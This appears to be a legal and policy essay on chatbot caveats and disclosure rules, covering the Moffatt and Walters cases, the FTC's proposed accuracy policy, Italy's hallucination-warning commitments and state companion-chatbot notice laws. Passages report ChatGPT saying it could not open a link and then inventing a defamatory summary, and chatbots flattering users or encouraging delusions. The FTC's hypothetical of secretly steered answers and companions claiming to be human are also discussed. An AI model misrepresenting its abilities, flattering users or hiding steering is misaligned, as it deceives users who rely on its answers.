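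The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on company chatbots. The tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The correct page contradicted the chatbot's answer rather than narrowing it, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website over another.

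*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) began when Fred Riehl, the editor of a news site about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. When he gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links, but then produced a summary. The summary said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial. One of the court's reasons was that OpenAI repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could produce false information.

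Moffatt had only the airline's website to go on, while Riehl had a copy of the complaint and had seen ChatGPT invent things before. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. OpenAI's warnings therefore reached a reader who hardly needed them, so his case is weak evidence that warnings protect ordinary users.

Moffatt was both the reader and the injured party, so a warning could have helped the person who stood to lose money. Walters, who sued OpenAI, could not have protected himself by reading its warnings because Riehl was the one using the product, but the warnings still counted against Walters.

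The reason is that the two claims had different requirements. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to decide whether the airline had carelessly given him inaccurate information and whether it was reasonable to rely on it. Walters, who sued for defamation, had to show that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would take the statement as fact, that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had a right to damages. The court decided against him on all three points, and he had conceded that he suffered no actual loss. OpenAI would have won on fault or damages alone, even if the court had given its warnings no weight in deciding how a reader would understand the answer.

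In *Walters*, ChatGPT said it could not open a link but also gave a summary of the link's contents. This contradiction helped OpenAI because it gave a reasonable reader grounds to disbelieve the summary. In advertising law, by contrast, contradictory messages expose the advertiser to liability, because some reasonable people will believe the false one.

Neither decision settles much beyond its facts, since they come from a Canadian small-claims tribunal and a state trial court and don't bind other US courts. A case would be harder to decide if the user had seen only "ChatGPT can make mistakes", had no copy of the document, believed the accusation and repeated it to the accused person's employer.

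### Informing users and moving the cost of errors

One can see OpenAI's success in *Walters* as a fair reward for candor. A company that knows its product makes mistakes should tell people, and it would have less reason to do so prominently if warnings had no legal value. Users often know things the company doesn't, such as how much depends on an answer and whether they have the original document at hand. Someone who wants a rough idea of a lawsuit may reasonably accept a risk that an editor about to publish should not. On this view, a well-placed caveat lets each user decide how carefully to check an answer.

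The less generous reading is that a caveat shifts the consequences of errors from the product's maker to its users, or even to third parties. It can do this without preventing many errors. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, although companies can introduce them easily.

Both readings can be true at once. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 1,000 customers and gives 20 of them a wrong answer that costs each one $600. If the airline is liable, it pays $12,000. Now suppose it adds a prominent caveat that removes its liability completely, and 10% of customers respond by checking. Two of the 20 avoid the loss, and the other 18 lose a total of $10,800. The caveat has reduced the total loss by $1,200, though 100 customers spent time checking, and has reduced the airline's bill by $12,000. If the airline could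 have prevented the errors for $5,000, it had a good financial reason to do so before the caveat but has much less reason afterwards.

The numbers are invented, and a better caveat would change them. If 90% of customers checked, losses would fall to $1,200, but 900 people would have to check to protect 18.

Real caveats rarely give such complete protection. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the protection from disclosure "appears limited", and cite *Moffatt* as an example. The Munich court that ruled on Google's AI Overviews also would not let the company rely on users to check. Tesla tells drivers that they must supervise, but heise online reports that it was still held partly liable, in a $243 million judgment, for a fatal crash with Enhanced Autopilot switched on.

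Lawyers have had less success in passing responsibility back. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned attorneys who filed AI-generated documents with invented citations, treating the errors as failures of professional verification rather than excusable mistakes by a tool. Lawyers have the duty and the means to check what they file, so holding them responsible is easier to defend than holding a bereaved airline customer responsible.

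A caveat hidden in the terms of use informs almost nobody, but a court may also give it little weight. A placement rule that moved the caveat to the top of every answer would inform more people, but it would also give the company better evidence that the user had been warned. Lawmakers could separate the two effects, for example by requiring the caveat and stating that compliance is no defense when someone reasonably relies on a wrong answer. The FTC already treats money-back guarantees similarly. A guarantee does not excuse a deceptive advertisement, although the FTC may consider an honored guarantee when deciding whether to prosecute.

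Leaving the loss with users is easier to justify if the caveat narrows the claim. A customer who reads "cannot answer questions about refunds" can phone the airline about a refund and use the chatbot for everything else. If the caveat is "can make mistakes", the same customer can avoid the loss only by checking every answer, including the correct ones, and the main reason to ask the chatbot was to avoid that work.

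## When a company must state a limitation at all

Placement rules apply only to caveats that a company has to give. A company that doesn't have to give a caveat may print it in gray type on a help page or leave it out. The guide on "free" doesn't require the tax helper's maker to mention mistakes. Other parts of consumer law may or may not require it, but that question is separate from how large the caveat should be or how close to the headline it should appear.

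A legislature can directly require companies to state a limitation, as several US states have done in laws on chatbots. Otherwise regulators have to derive the duty from general consumer law, and they have looked for it in both AI companies' claims and their omissions.

### Claims and omissions

A company must state a caveat if one of its claims would mislead people without it. For example, the company that calls the tax helper "free" must disclose the monthly charge unless it drops that word.

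A company can also mislead people by omitting a material fact. For example, an advertisement might read only "AI tax helper" when the model learned its tax rules before the latest change in rates. The wording isn't false, but buyers expect a tax product to use current rates. Since the company has no claim to reword, it has to either disclose that the rates are out of date or update them.

The FTC applies its usual test for deception to both situations, according to *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. But the lawyer Bilal Sayyed explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the evidence it needs varies. If an implied claim isn't reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers infer it. With omissions, it can sometimes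 presume what consumers believe but must otherwise prove it. It presumes that express claims are material, as are implied claims about central characteristics such as performance or safety, but it has promised "special caution" with other implied claims. A duty to mention errors is therefore easiest to establish against a company that has advertised an accuracy rate, and hardest against one that has said little about accuracy.

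### Advertised accuracy

Most of the FTC's AI cases so far have been about express claims. Three digital rights nonprofits, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), list several in a joint comment to the agency. One company overstated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, and another claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. The nonprofits point out that the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it.

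Texas applied similar reasoning to hallucinations, the false statements that language models write as fluently as true ones. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to disclose clearly and conspicuously what any such figure in its marketing means and how the company calculates it, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

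Hospitals need the definition because the rate affects how carefully staff should check. At the advertised rate, a hospital that produced 2,000 summaries a day would see a severe error about once every 50 days. At one in 1,000, it would see two a day. If the company counts only the worst errors as severe, staff may see many other errors that the rate doesn't include.

The settlement requires Pieces to explain its figures only because it publishes them. A competitor that advertised no error rate would have nothing to explain, and its hospital customers would know even less. A duty that depends on claims can fall most heavily on companies that volunteer information, which is one reason for regulators to look beyond express claims.

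### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC released its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, 2026. President Trump had directed the agency in a December 2025 executive order to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models", according to the FTC's press release (2026). The commission voted 2–0 to publish the proposal.

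The FTC begins by arguing, in the passage Sayyed quotes, that AI companies have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim for the best output possible within technological and resource constraints. It cites slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". It adds that consumers have come to trust these systems with questions about health, money and relationships, and that they accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, summarizes the FTC as concluding that consumers reasonably expect accuracy to come first unless a company tells them otherwise.

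On this theory, a company is likely to deceive people if it deliberately steers answers toward an objective that users neither requested nor expect, without adequately disclosing it. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to change factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The company's motive doesn't matter, whether it wants to promote its own politics, respond to public pressure or avoid liability under a state law. The FTC names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that could push companies to do this.

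The theory combines both grounds for a duty to disclose. The marketing implies that the system is trying to give the best answer, and the company omits the fact that the system is also trying to do something else.

Pursuing several objectives is not deceptive in itself. *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a passage in which the FTC accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with being brief, clear and relevant. Users may even ask for something inaccurate, for entertainment. According to Sayyed, the FTC also exempts some refusals to produce harmful material and limits that protect cybersecurity.

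### Why ordinary hallucinations fall outside it

The FTC says in a footnote that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves" raise issues under Section 5, because they result from technological and resource limits and not from a decision to pursue something users don't expect. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that a company could still deceive people by misrepresenting how likely hallucinations are. Pieces' alleged conduct would fit that description.

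The warning "AI can make mistakes" therefore has almost no role in the proposal. It describes failures that the FTC does not consider deceptive on their own. The FTC does consider hidden objectives deceptive, but a user who reads the warning would think of accidental errors, not a deliberate change to the answer.

Sayyed calls the distinction sensible and wants the FTC to keep and expand it. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), in a comment joined by 20 other attorneys general, warns that the distinction may not last, because developers may become able to prevent hallucinations, and any that remained would then result from design choices.

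Some cases are already hard to classify. A company might choose a cheaper model that makes twice as many errors and call that a resource limit. Or it might train a model to guess when it doesn't know, because users like getting an answer. Neither company intends any particular falsehood, but both have put another goal ahead of accuracy. The FTC's exemption makes good sense for errors that no developer knows how to avoid, but it is less convincing for errors a company has decided to tolerate, particularly if it doesn't tell users.

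The 90% figure also raises doubts about the exemption. The FTC cites it to show how much harm hidden steering could do, but people who don't check answers are equally exposed to hallucinations. However, they may skip the check because little depends on the answer, even though they know it could be wrong.

Other regulators have been stricter about ordinary errors. Consumer Finance Monitor contrasts the exemption with 2023 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a separate federal agency. The bureau warned that if the law requires a financial institution to give accurate information, a chatbot's wrong answer may violate that obligation. For a bank with that obligation, a caveat beside a wrong answer is a poor substitute for a correct one.

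### What the FTC wants from a disclosure

In the FTC's view, a company can avoid deception by changing what users expect. To do that, it would have to state clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request or would otherwise expect.

The company can't bury the statement in its terms of service. The marketing trade site PPC Land reports in *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) that the FTC also thinks a company is unlikely to satisfy the standard by showing a notice once and then moving it into the fine print. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

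Persistence adds to the older guidance, which is mostly about placing a disclosure beside a claim. People read an advertisement once, so a condition beside the headline is there when it matters. A chatbot user, though, may sign up in January and ask about their pension in June, long after forgetting a notice on the registration page.

Wording the disclosure is another obstacle. Steptoe concludes that boilerplate is unlikely to be enough, but finds little guidance on what would be. In Consumer Finance Monitor's reading, a disclosure must plainly dispel the idea that the company designed the system to give the most accurate answer. "Our AI balances many goals" would probably fail. "This assistant adjusts its ranking of job applicants to reduce differences between groups" is much better because it identifies the task and the change. But if a company advertises a "truth-seeking" chatbot and then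 discloses that the chatbot puts something else ahead of the truth, the disclosure may contradict the slogan instead of narrowing it, so changing the slogan would be safer.

### Objections to the proposal

Several commenters doubt that consumers have received the promise the FTC describes. The three digital-rights groups point out that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although it requires companies to have evidence for their own claims. They also observe that xAI and Anthropic don't make the same promise when they advertise Grok as "truth-seeking" and Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure." Sayyed considers much of the quoted marketing puffery, vague boasting that consumers don't take literally. He accepts that the 90% figure may show reliance, but says it doesn't show what people believe about how developers train their models.

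These criticisms are persuasive against a single promise covering the whole industry. They are weaker for factual questions, since someone who asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed surely expects it to try to give the right date. The FTC could also gather much of the missing evidence with a survey. Sayyed suggests that it use its power to demand information from companies to learn what they represent, what consumers expect and whether the suspected steering happens.

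Accuracy is a less useful standard for many other requests. Sayyed mentions marriage advice and persuasive essay drafts, for which well-designed systems could give many defensible answers. ACT, a trade group for app developers, similarly wants the final statement to reflect that expectations vary with a product's purpose, audience and disclosures.

Another complaint, from Sayyed, is that the FTC is selective. Safety refusals also keep users from getting what they asked for, Sayyed argues, so if undisclosed steering is deceptive, companies should have to disclose both safety refusals and adjustments for equity, or neither, unless evidence shows that consumers expect only one of them. The Massachusetts Attorney General and the other state officials reject the idea that adjustments to prevent discrimination make a system less accurate. They think most consumers expect the products they buy to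 comply with the law.

Much of the opposition is about state power. The FTC contends that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with Section 5, even though the FTC Act does not expressly override them. EPIC, a privacy research group, replies in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying a state AI law is not deceptive and that only Congress can displace such laws. The state attorneys general would leave the decision to Congress and the courts.

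Sayyed argues that the FTC's own treatment of disclosure can resolve the conflict. If a clear statement changes what consumers expect, a company can adjust its hiring tool to satisfy Colorado's law, tell customers it has done so, and comply with both laws. This seems right wherever a company can describe the adjustment plainly. The digital-rights groups are open to requirements to disclose facts, but they would still object if the FTC made the company declare that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which they regard as compelled speech.

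The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the document as proposed, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Like the guide on "free", a final version would not be a binding rule.

### Italy's cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI

Italy's regulator began with the errors that the FTC leaves aside. On April 30, 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026), which also enforces consumer law, announced that it had closed three investigations into how chatbot providers inform people about hallucinations. The companies were DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France and Scaleup Yazilim of Turkey, which runs the NOVA AI service.

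The caveat in DeepSeek's chat window was a single line in English, "AI-generated, for reference only". The authority complained that this did not properly inform Italian users. Even for someone who reads English, the line is closer to a disclaimer than a warning. Users can learn from it that a machine wrote the answer and that they shouldn't rely on it too heavily, but not that the machine may have invented the facts.

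The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the authority suspected a breach of Articles 20, 21 and 22 of Italy's Consumer Code. The authority reasoned that without a clear, immediate and intelligible warning, people could not make an informed decision about whether to use the services. Article 22 covers misleading omissions, and it treats material information that a trader presents unclearly or too late as if the trader had left it out. A warning in English in an Italian product can therefore be an omission even though it is on the screen, so in Italy the way a company shows a caveat can affect whether it has legally given one.

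The companies offered commitments that apply at different points in a customer's use of the product:

| Place | What the companies agreed to show |
|---|---|
| Before purchase or registration | Clear warnings that generated content may be unreliable and that users should verify it |
| Permanently under the chat window | A warning in Italian about hallucinations, with links to more information |
| In a banner for legal, medical and financial questions | A further warning on topics where relying on a wrong answer could do direct harm |

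The warning before registration is closest to the FTC's idea of "at the outset", because it comes while people are deciding whether to use the service. Unlike that warning, the line under the chat window is still there when users ask later questions, but only the banner depends on what they ask.

Mistral's commitments are the most detailed about placement. The Next Web reports that Mistral agreed to display wording such as "Le Chat may make mistakes. Please check responses" in its chatbot. It also agreed to translate its terms of service into Italian, mention in them that outputs may be unreliable, and make them easier to reach from the homepage, the login and registration pages, the app stores and the chat.

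People could also have mistaken NOVA AI for a single AI, when it is an interface to several other companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Scaleup agreed to explain this and to make clear that NOVA AI does not combine or process the chatbots' answers. This caveat may affect more decisions than the one about hallucinations, since a customer who learns what NOVA AI does can go directly to one of those chatbots.

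Of the three, only DeepSeek agreed both to warn about hallucinations and to invest in technology to reduce them. It recognized that current methods cannot prevent them entirely. The FTC gives much the same limitation as a reason not to treat hallucinations as deceptive. The Italian authority holds that, before relying on an answer, users should know about errors that no company can eliminate.

The Italian approach better fits the reasoning behind omission rules, because a fact can be material even if the company can't change it. A cooler that doesn't keep food safe on a hot day needs a warning whether or not a better cooler is possible. But the argument for a general notice weakens as more people learn that chatbots make mistakes, because omitting what customers already know rarely misleads them. A company would find it harder to defend silence about a specific weakness that customers can't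 guess, such as a tax helper's outdated rates.

The cases are also weak precedents, because the authority made no finding that the companies had broken the law, and accepting the commitments was an easy way for the companies to avoid a possible fine. The Next Web reports that if the companies failed to comply within 120 days, the authority could reopen the cases and impose fines of up to about $11.6 million.

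Nobody appears to have published data on the effects of the new warnings. DeepSeek had to send the authority a compliance report, which can show that the company put the promised text in the promised places. Testing whether the warnings worked would require comparing how often Italian users check or reject wrong answers with and without them. The authority didn't need that evidence to close the cases, because it was concerned with whether the companies had informed people.

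### The attorneys general's letter

A few months earlier, in December 2025, 42 American state attorneys general had written to leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs, meaning answers that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. Among other safeguards, they asked for similarly permanent warnings, visible on the screen where users type.

Their concern is hard to place within the FTC's later distinction between steering and hallucination. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion gives a false answer, but possibly because its developer trained it to produce answers people like. If the developer did this to keep people using the product and did not disclose it, the FTC's theory could in principle cover the result, although the agency's own examples are about ideology. "AI can make mistakes" would again describe the risk poorly, because a user whose chatbot keeps agreeing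 needs to know that its agreement is weak evidence of being right.

The letter is a request, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. To enforce it in a state with no statute requiring such a warning, an attorney general would have to persuade a court that omitting the warning is deceptive or unfair. That would probably be easier if the company had advertised its chatbot as a source of honest advice.

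## What "at the outset" can mean in a conversation

A legislature that requires a notice also has to decide when users will see it. The FTC can tell advertisers to state their conditions "at the outset" because an advertisement has one beginning, but "the outset" of using a chatbot could mean several moments. Suppose a man subscribes in January to a companion chatbot, which can keep up a friendly or romantic relationship with its user. He first uses it that evening, returns most nights, and in June asks whether he can stop taking his antidepressants. The company could warn him when he pays, when he first opens the app, when he starts the June session, or beside the answer about the drug.

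Only an early caveat can affect a user's decision to use the product. A caveat beside the answer is fresh in his mind when he needs it, but by then he may have trusted the chatbot for months. Lawmakers have tried or considered nearly all of these moments, mostly for identity notices.

### Before the first message

At the moment of purchase, the customer can still refuse. Under section 1 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a company cannot charge a consumer for an AI subscription until it has disclosed the key terms and the consumer has accepted them, both in writing. The terms include any limits the company may impose on use, and whether it can reduce or remove features later. A second bill, signed in June, limited this duty to companies that make generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, according to *Connecticut Extends AI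 Regulation to Subscriptions*, an article on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The duty took effect on October 1, 2026.

In a consumer product, a cap like Copilot's 80,000 words per summary would probably belong in this notice and not on a support page. It is less clear whether the notice must mention errors. The legislature asked for all "material information" a reasonable consumer needs to decide on the purchase, which could include a known weakness. But its examples are limits that a company sets, and a model's error rate is not that kind of limit. The notice also doesn't reach people who use a free version.

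The European Union chose first use as the deadline for disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under paragraph 5, people must get that information clearly and "at the latest at the time of the first interaction". The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date the article starts to apply. Paragraph 5 doesn't require providers to repeat the notice, so a company could comply by notifying the man once in January and not again in June. This is reasonable for an identity notice, since the chatbot will still be an AI. A single early notice would suit a limitation statement less well, because a new user doesn't yet know which limitations will matter.

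Utah's HB 452 of 2025 requires suppliers of mental health chatbots that use generative AI to repeat their AI disclosure in some cases, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before a user can reach its features, whenever the user asks, and at the start of an interaction if the user has been away for more than seven days. The seven-day rule helps people who may have forgotten the first notice, but it never applies to someone who talks to the chatbot every night, so the heaviest users may see the notice only once.

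### At each session and every few hours

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to notify users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the beginning of any interaction, though this "need not exceed once per day", and repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The rule took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

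The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has the same three-hour interval for adults but no daily limit on the opening notice. If the operator knows a user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors, the notice must appear at the beginning and then every hour. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) reports that Georgia uses the same intervals.

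Connecticut gives companies a choice, also from January 2027. They can keep a written notice visible throughout the interaction, or they can give one at the start of the first interaction in any 24-hour period and repeat it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The duty applies only if the companion would lead a reasonable person to believe it was human.

California and Oregon have a similar condition for adults, but no schedule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires an operator to give a clear and conspicuous notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, but doesn't specify when. For users it knows are minors, the operator must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. An earlier version of the bill would have required notices at the start and every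 three hours for every user, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Oregon's lawmakers also relaxed their original plan. As introduced, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) would have required an identity notice before each response and an hourly break reminder for minors. The version that passed required only a notice on the platform for adults and reminders every three hours for minors.

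A notice before each response would have guaranteed that every answer came with one. But if a chatbot replies every two minutes, a six-and-a-half-hour conversation would contain 195 identical notices. Users are likely to stop noticing a message they see that often, an effect known as habituation.

### On request, or always on the screen

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), known as SB 226, requires a business that uses generative AI to talk to a customer in an ordinary consumer transaction to disclose this when the customer asks. The question must be "a clear and unambiguous request". Someone who asks "Am I talking to a person?" is paying attention to the answer. But customers who never suspect an AI won't ask, and an identity notice could help them most. A customer who remarks "you're very patient for this time of night" may suspect an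 AI but probably hasn't asked clearly enough to trigger the requirement.

Utah is stricter with licensed occupations, such as nursing and accounting. If a client's interaction with the AI is high-risk, for example because it involves medical or financial advice, the professional must disclose the AI without being asked. They must do this aloud at the start of a spoken interaction, or in writing before a written one begins. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, SB 226 narrowed an earlier duty that covered regulated professions more generally.

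SB 226 also uses the FTC's phrase. It protects a business from enforcement of these disclosure duties if its AI clearly and conspicuously identifies itself "at the outset" of any interaction and "throughout the interaction". The second requirement goes beyond the FTC's guidance for advertisements. The bill doesn't define "throughout", but Utah's consumer protection division can make rules about which forms of disclosure qualify. Because fines can reach $2,500 per violation, many businesses may prefer a permanent label to judging whether each customer has asked clearly enough.

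A permanent label would still be on the screen when the man asks about his antidepressants, and it wouldn't interrupt him. It is also easy to ignore, and it can't work in a phone call. California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, deals with the second problem by setting a different position for each medium. It covers health care providers that use generative AI to write to or speak with patients about clinical matters:

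| Medium | Where the notice goes |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other occasional messages | Prominently at the beginning of each one |
| Live chat | Prominently throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and at the end |
| Video | Prominently throughout |

A patient can look back at the top of a letter but can't replay the start of a phone call, so a patient on the phone hears the notice twice. The provider also has to explain how to reach a human, so the patient can act on the notice. These requirements don't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message before it goes out.

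### Counting notices under Washington's rule

An adult in Washington who talks to a companion chatbot for six and a half hours without a break must get at least three notices, at the start, after three hours and after six. A minor must get seven, one at the start and one after each full hour. If the adult instead has twenty ten-minute conversations, and each counts as a separate interaction, the adult gets twenty notices in a total of three hours and 20 minutes of conversation, compared with two for a single conversation of that length.

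The short conversations therefore produce a notice every ten minutes, while the long one produces one about every two hours and ten minutes. This is an odd result for a law that the Washington State Legislature justified partly by the effects of "prolonged" conversations.

Even with full compliance, an adult can receive a harmful answer almost three hours after the last notice. If the man asks about his antidepressants two hours and 50 minutes into a session, the notice at the start is long past and the next one is ten minutes away. For a minor, the gap can be almost an hour.

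The table compares the minimum number of notices under each law, assuming that all the short conversations take place on one day and that none counts as a continuation of the one before.

| State | Adult, 6.5 hours without a break | Minor, 6.5 hours without a break | Adult, twenty ten-minute conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| New York | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Connecticut, if the company chooses timed notices | 3 | 7 | 1 |
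| California and Oregon | No schedule | One disclosure and 2 break reminders | No schedule |

New York's daily limit spares people who use a companion in short bursts from repeated notices, but it also allows longer gaps between notices. A user who sees the notice during a quick chat at 8 a.m. need not see it again when a new conversation starts at 8 p.m. The next notice isn't due until 11 p.m., three hours into the conversation, so a user could get an answer at 10:59 p.m. almost 15 hours after last seeing the notice.

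All these counts depend on what an "interaction" is, and Washington's law doesn't define the word. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* raises the same difficulty about "continuing" interactions in California, where it is unclear if a trip to the restroom resets the clock. Suppose an adult in Washington starts chatting at 11 a.m., stops at noon and returns to the same chat at 1:30 p.m. If the return begins a new interaction, a notice is due immediately. If the old interaction continued through the break, the notice is due at 2 p.m. If only time spent chatting counts, it is due at 3:30 p.m.

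There are textual arguments for both readings. Washington's law defines a companion as a system that can sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions", which suggests that each visit is a separate interaction and supports the count of twenty. But an earlier version, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), required a notice at the beginning of the interaction and whenever the user began a new session. A company could argue that a new session must therefore be different from a new interaction, and that lawmakers decided against a notice for each session when they dropped the new-session requirement.

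Oregon requires reminders for minors every three hours "of interaction", without the word "continuing" that California uses. If a teenager's twenty short conversations add up to more than three hours, a literal reading would require one break reminder in Oregon but none in California.

Companies that operate in several states may avoid some of these questions by adopting the strictest schedule. Gluck suggests in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that Washington's hourly rule for minors could lead some companies to show hourly notices to everyone rather than work out who is a minor. An adult's long conversation would then carry seven notices instead of three.

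### Notices about identity, not about errors

The man learns only that the chatbot isn't human, however often he sees these notices. He probably knew that when he subscribed, and it doesn't help him judge the answer about his medication. The notices would greatly help someone who wrongly believed a doctor was typing. But someone who knows it is an AI and thinks AI is reliable about drugs needs a limitation statement, which most of these laws don't require.

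The closest exception is in section 6 of the Connecticut act. A companion designed to deliver mental health services may offer them to a minor only if it meets several conditions, including displaying clearly and conspicuously at the beginning of each interaction that it is not a licensed mental health professional. This disclosure is more useful than "not human" because it concerns the kind of help the minor is looking for. California requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", but it allows the disclosure to appear anywhere on the app or website and specifies neither its timing nor the reason for the warning.

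Under the earlier version of Washington's law, an operator would have had to tell users seeking medical advice that the chatbot was not a health care professional and that people should not use it for such advice. The legislature left this statement out of the final law. In principle, it would have covered the antidepressant question. But the duty depended on what the user was asking, while the notice was due at the beginning of the interaction, every three hours and at each new session. An operator can't know at the beginning what someone will ask 40 minutes later. The Italian banner for medical, legal and financial questions avoids this mismatch.

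The laws on companion chatbots also exclude many of the products whose errors cost people money. California exempts bots used only for customer service, and the other states have similar exemptions with varying conditions, so these laws usually wouldn't cover an airline's chatbot that misstates the refund policy. It is less clear whether they cover general-purpose chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that California and Washington define a companion by what the system can do, which could include assistants and tutors not sold as companions.

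A chatbot could display a notice at the right time and then deny it in the next reply. Washington and Connecticut address this problem by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the notice. The FTC's 2023 definition has a similar rule for advertisements, but an advertiser can check the finished text before anyone sees it.

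### Whether repeated reminders help

The case for reminders rests on how people use companion chatbots. In its findings, the Washington State Legislature describes long, personalized conversations that adapt to the user's emotions and may influence what the user believes and does. It sees a greater risk that the distinction between human and machine will blur for minors. If that happens gradually, a notice at the start comes too early, while the user still knows what the chatbot is. A reminder after three hours comes when the user may be more inclined to see the chatbot as human.

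A reminder can also be useful as an interruption. New York's governor listed the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use", and California and Oregon require that reminders shown to minors suggest a break. A teenager who already knows the companion is software might still put the phone down when the reminder appears. Companies that earn more when people stay longer have little reason to interrupt them voluntarily.

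In a 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo object to repeated reminders. They argue that many users already know they are talking to a machine, so reminding them may not help. They also argue that a reminder that their companion isn't human could distress isolated people, who may have turned to a chatbot because they have nobody else. They are arguing about likely effects, not reporting a trial that compared users with and without reminders. But Washington's findings are also assertions, and the legislature cites no test of a three-hour notice in the law.

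The first part of the objection is strong against a reminder meant only to inform, but weaker against one meant to prompt a break, since people can know they are talking to an AI and still lose track of time. The possible distress is harder to dismiss because it would affect the users these laws are most meant to protect. A user who has just described suicidal thoughts might receive a crisis line number, which Washington also requires, and then a notice that they have not been talking to a human.

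Connecticut's permanent notice would avoid that abrupt moment, but it would also lose the benefit of interrupting the user. A company could also use gentler wording, such as "It's been three hours, this might be a good time for a break," instead of a bare statement that the companion isn't real, although in Washington it would still have to include the identity notice. Washington requires the notice "at least" every three hours, so a company could show it after two and a half hours, during small talk, to make it less likely that the deadline arrives in the middle of a crisis.

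## Whether people who see a general warning use answers differently

Legislatures have set rules for when chatbots must show notices without citing tests of whether such notices work. Researchers have started to test them, mostly general ones such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which are worded the same for every answer.

Most adults already think that generative AI can make mistakes, so a general warning is not news to them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 1,503 people in the United States by Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, a nonprofit that produces public service advertising. In May 2025, 70% of respondents thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking,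 75% said they check results at least some of the time.

This can be consistent with the FTC's figure that consumers accept answers without checking more than 90% of the time. The survey measures the share of people who check answers, while the FTC's figure is the share of answers accepted unchecked. Someone who checks one answer in 20 belongs to the 75% and still accepts 95% of answers unchecked. People may also overstate how often they check.

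Respondents also marked the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. About 1.5 people marked "AI can make mistakes" as helpful for each person who marked it as unhelpful. For "Verify the results", the ratio was four to one. But people can ignore a phrase they like or act on one that annoys them, so measuring the effect on behavior requires an experiment.

### Medical students who rarely took the advice

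Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their choice. A randomly chosen group saw the feedback with a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

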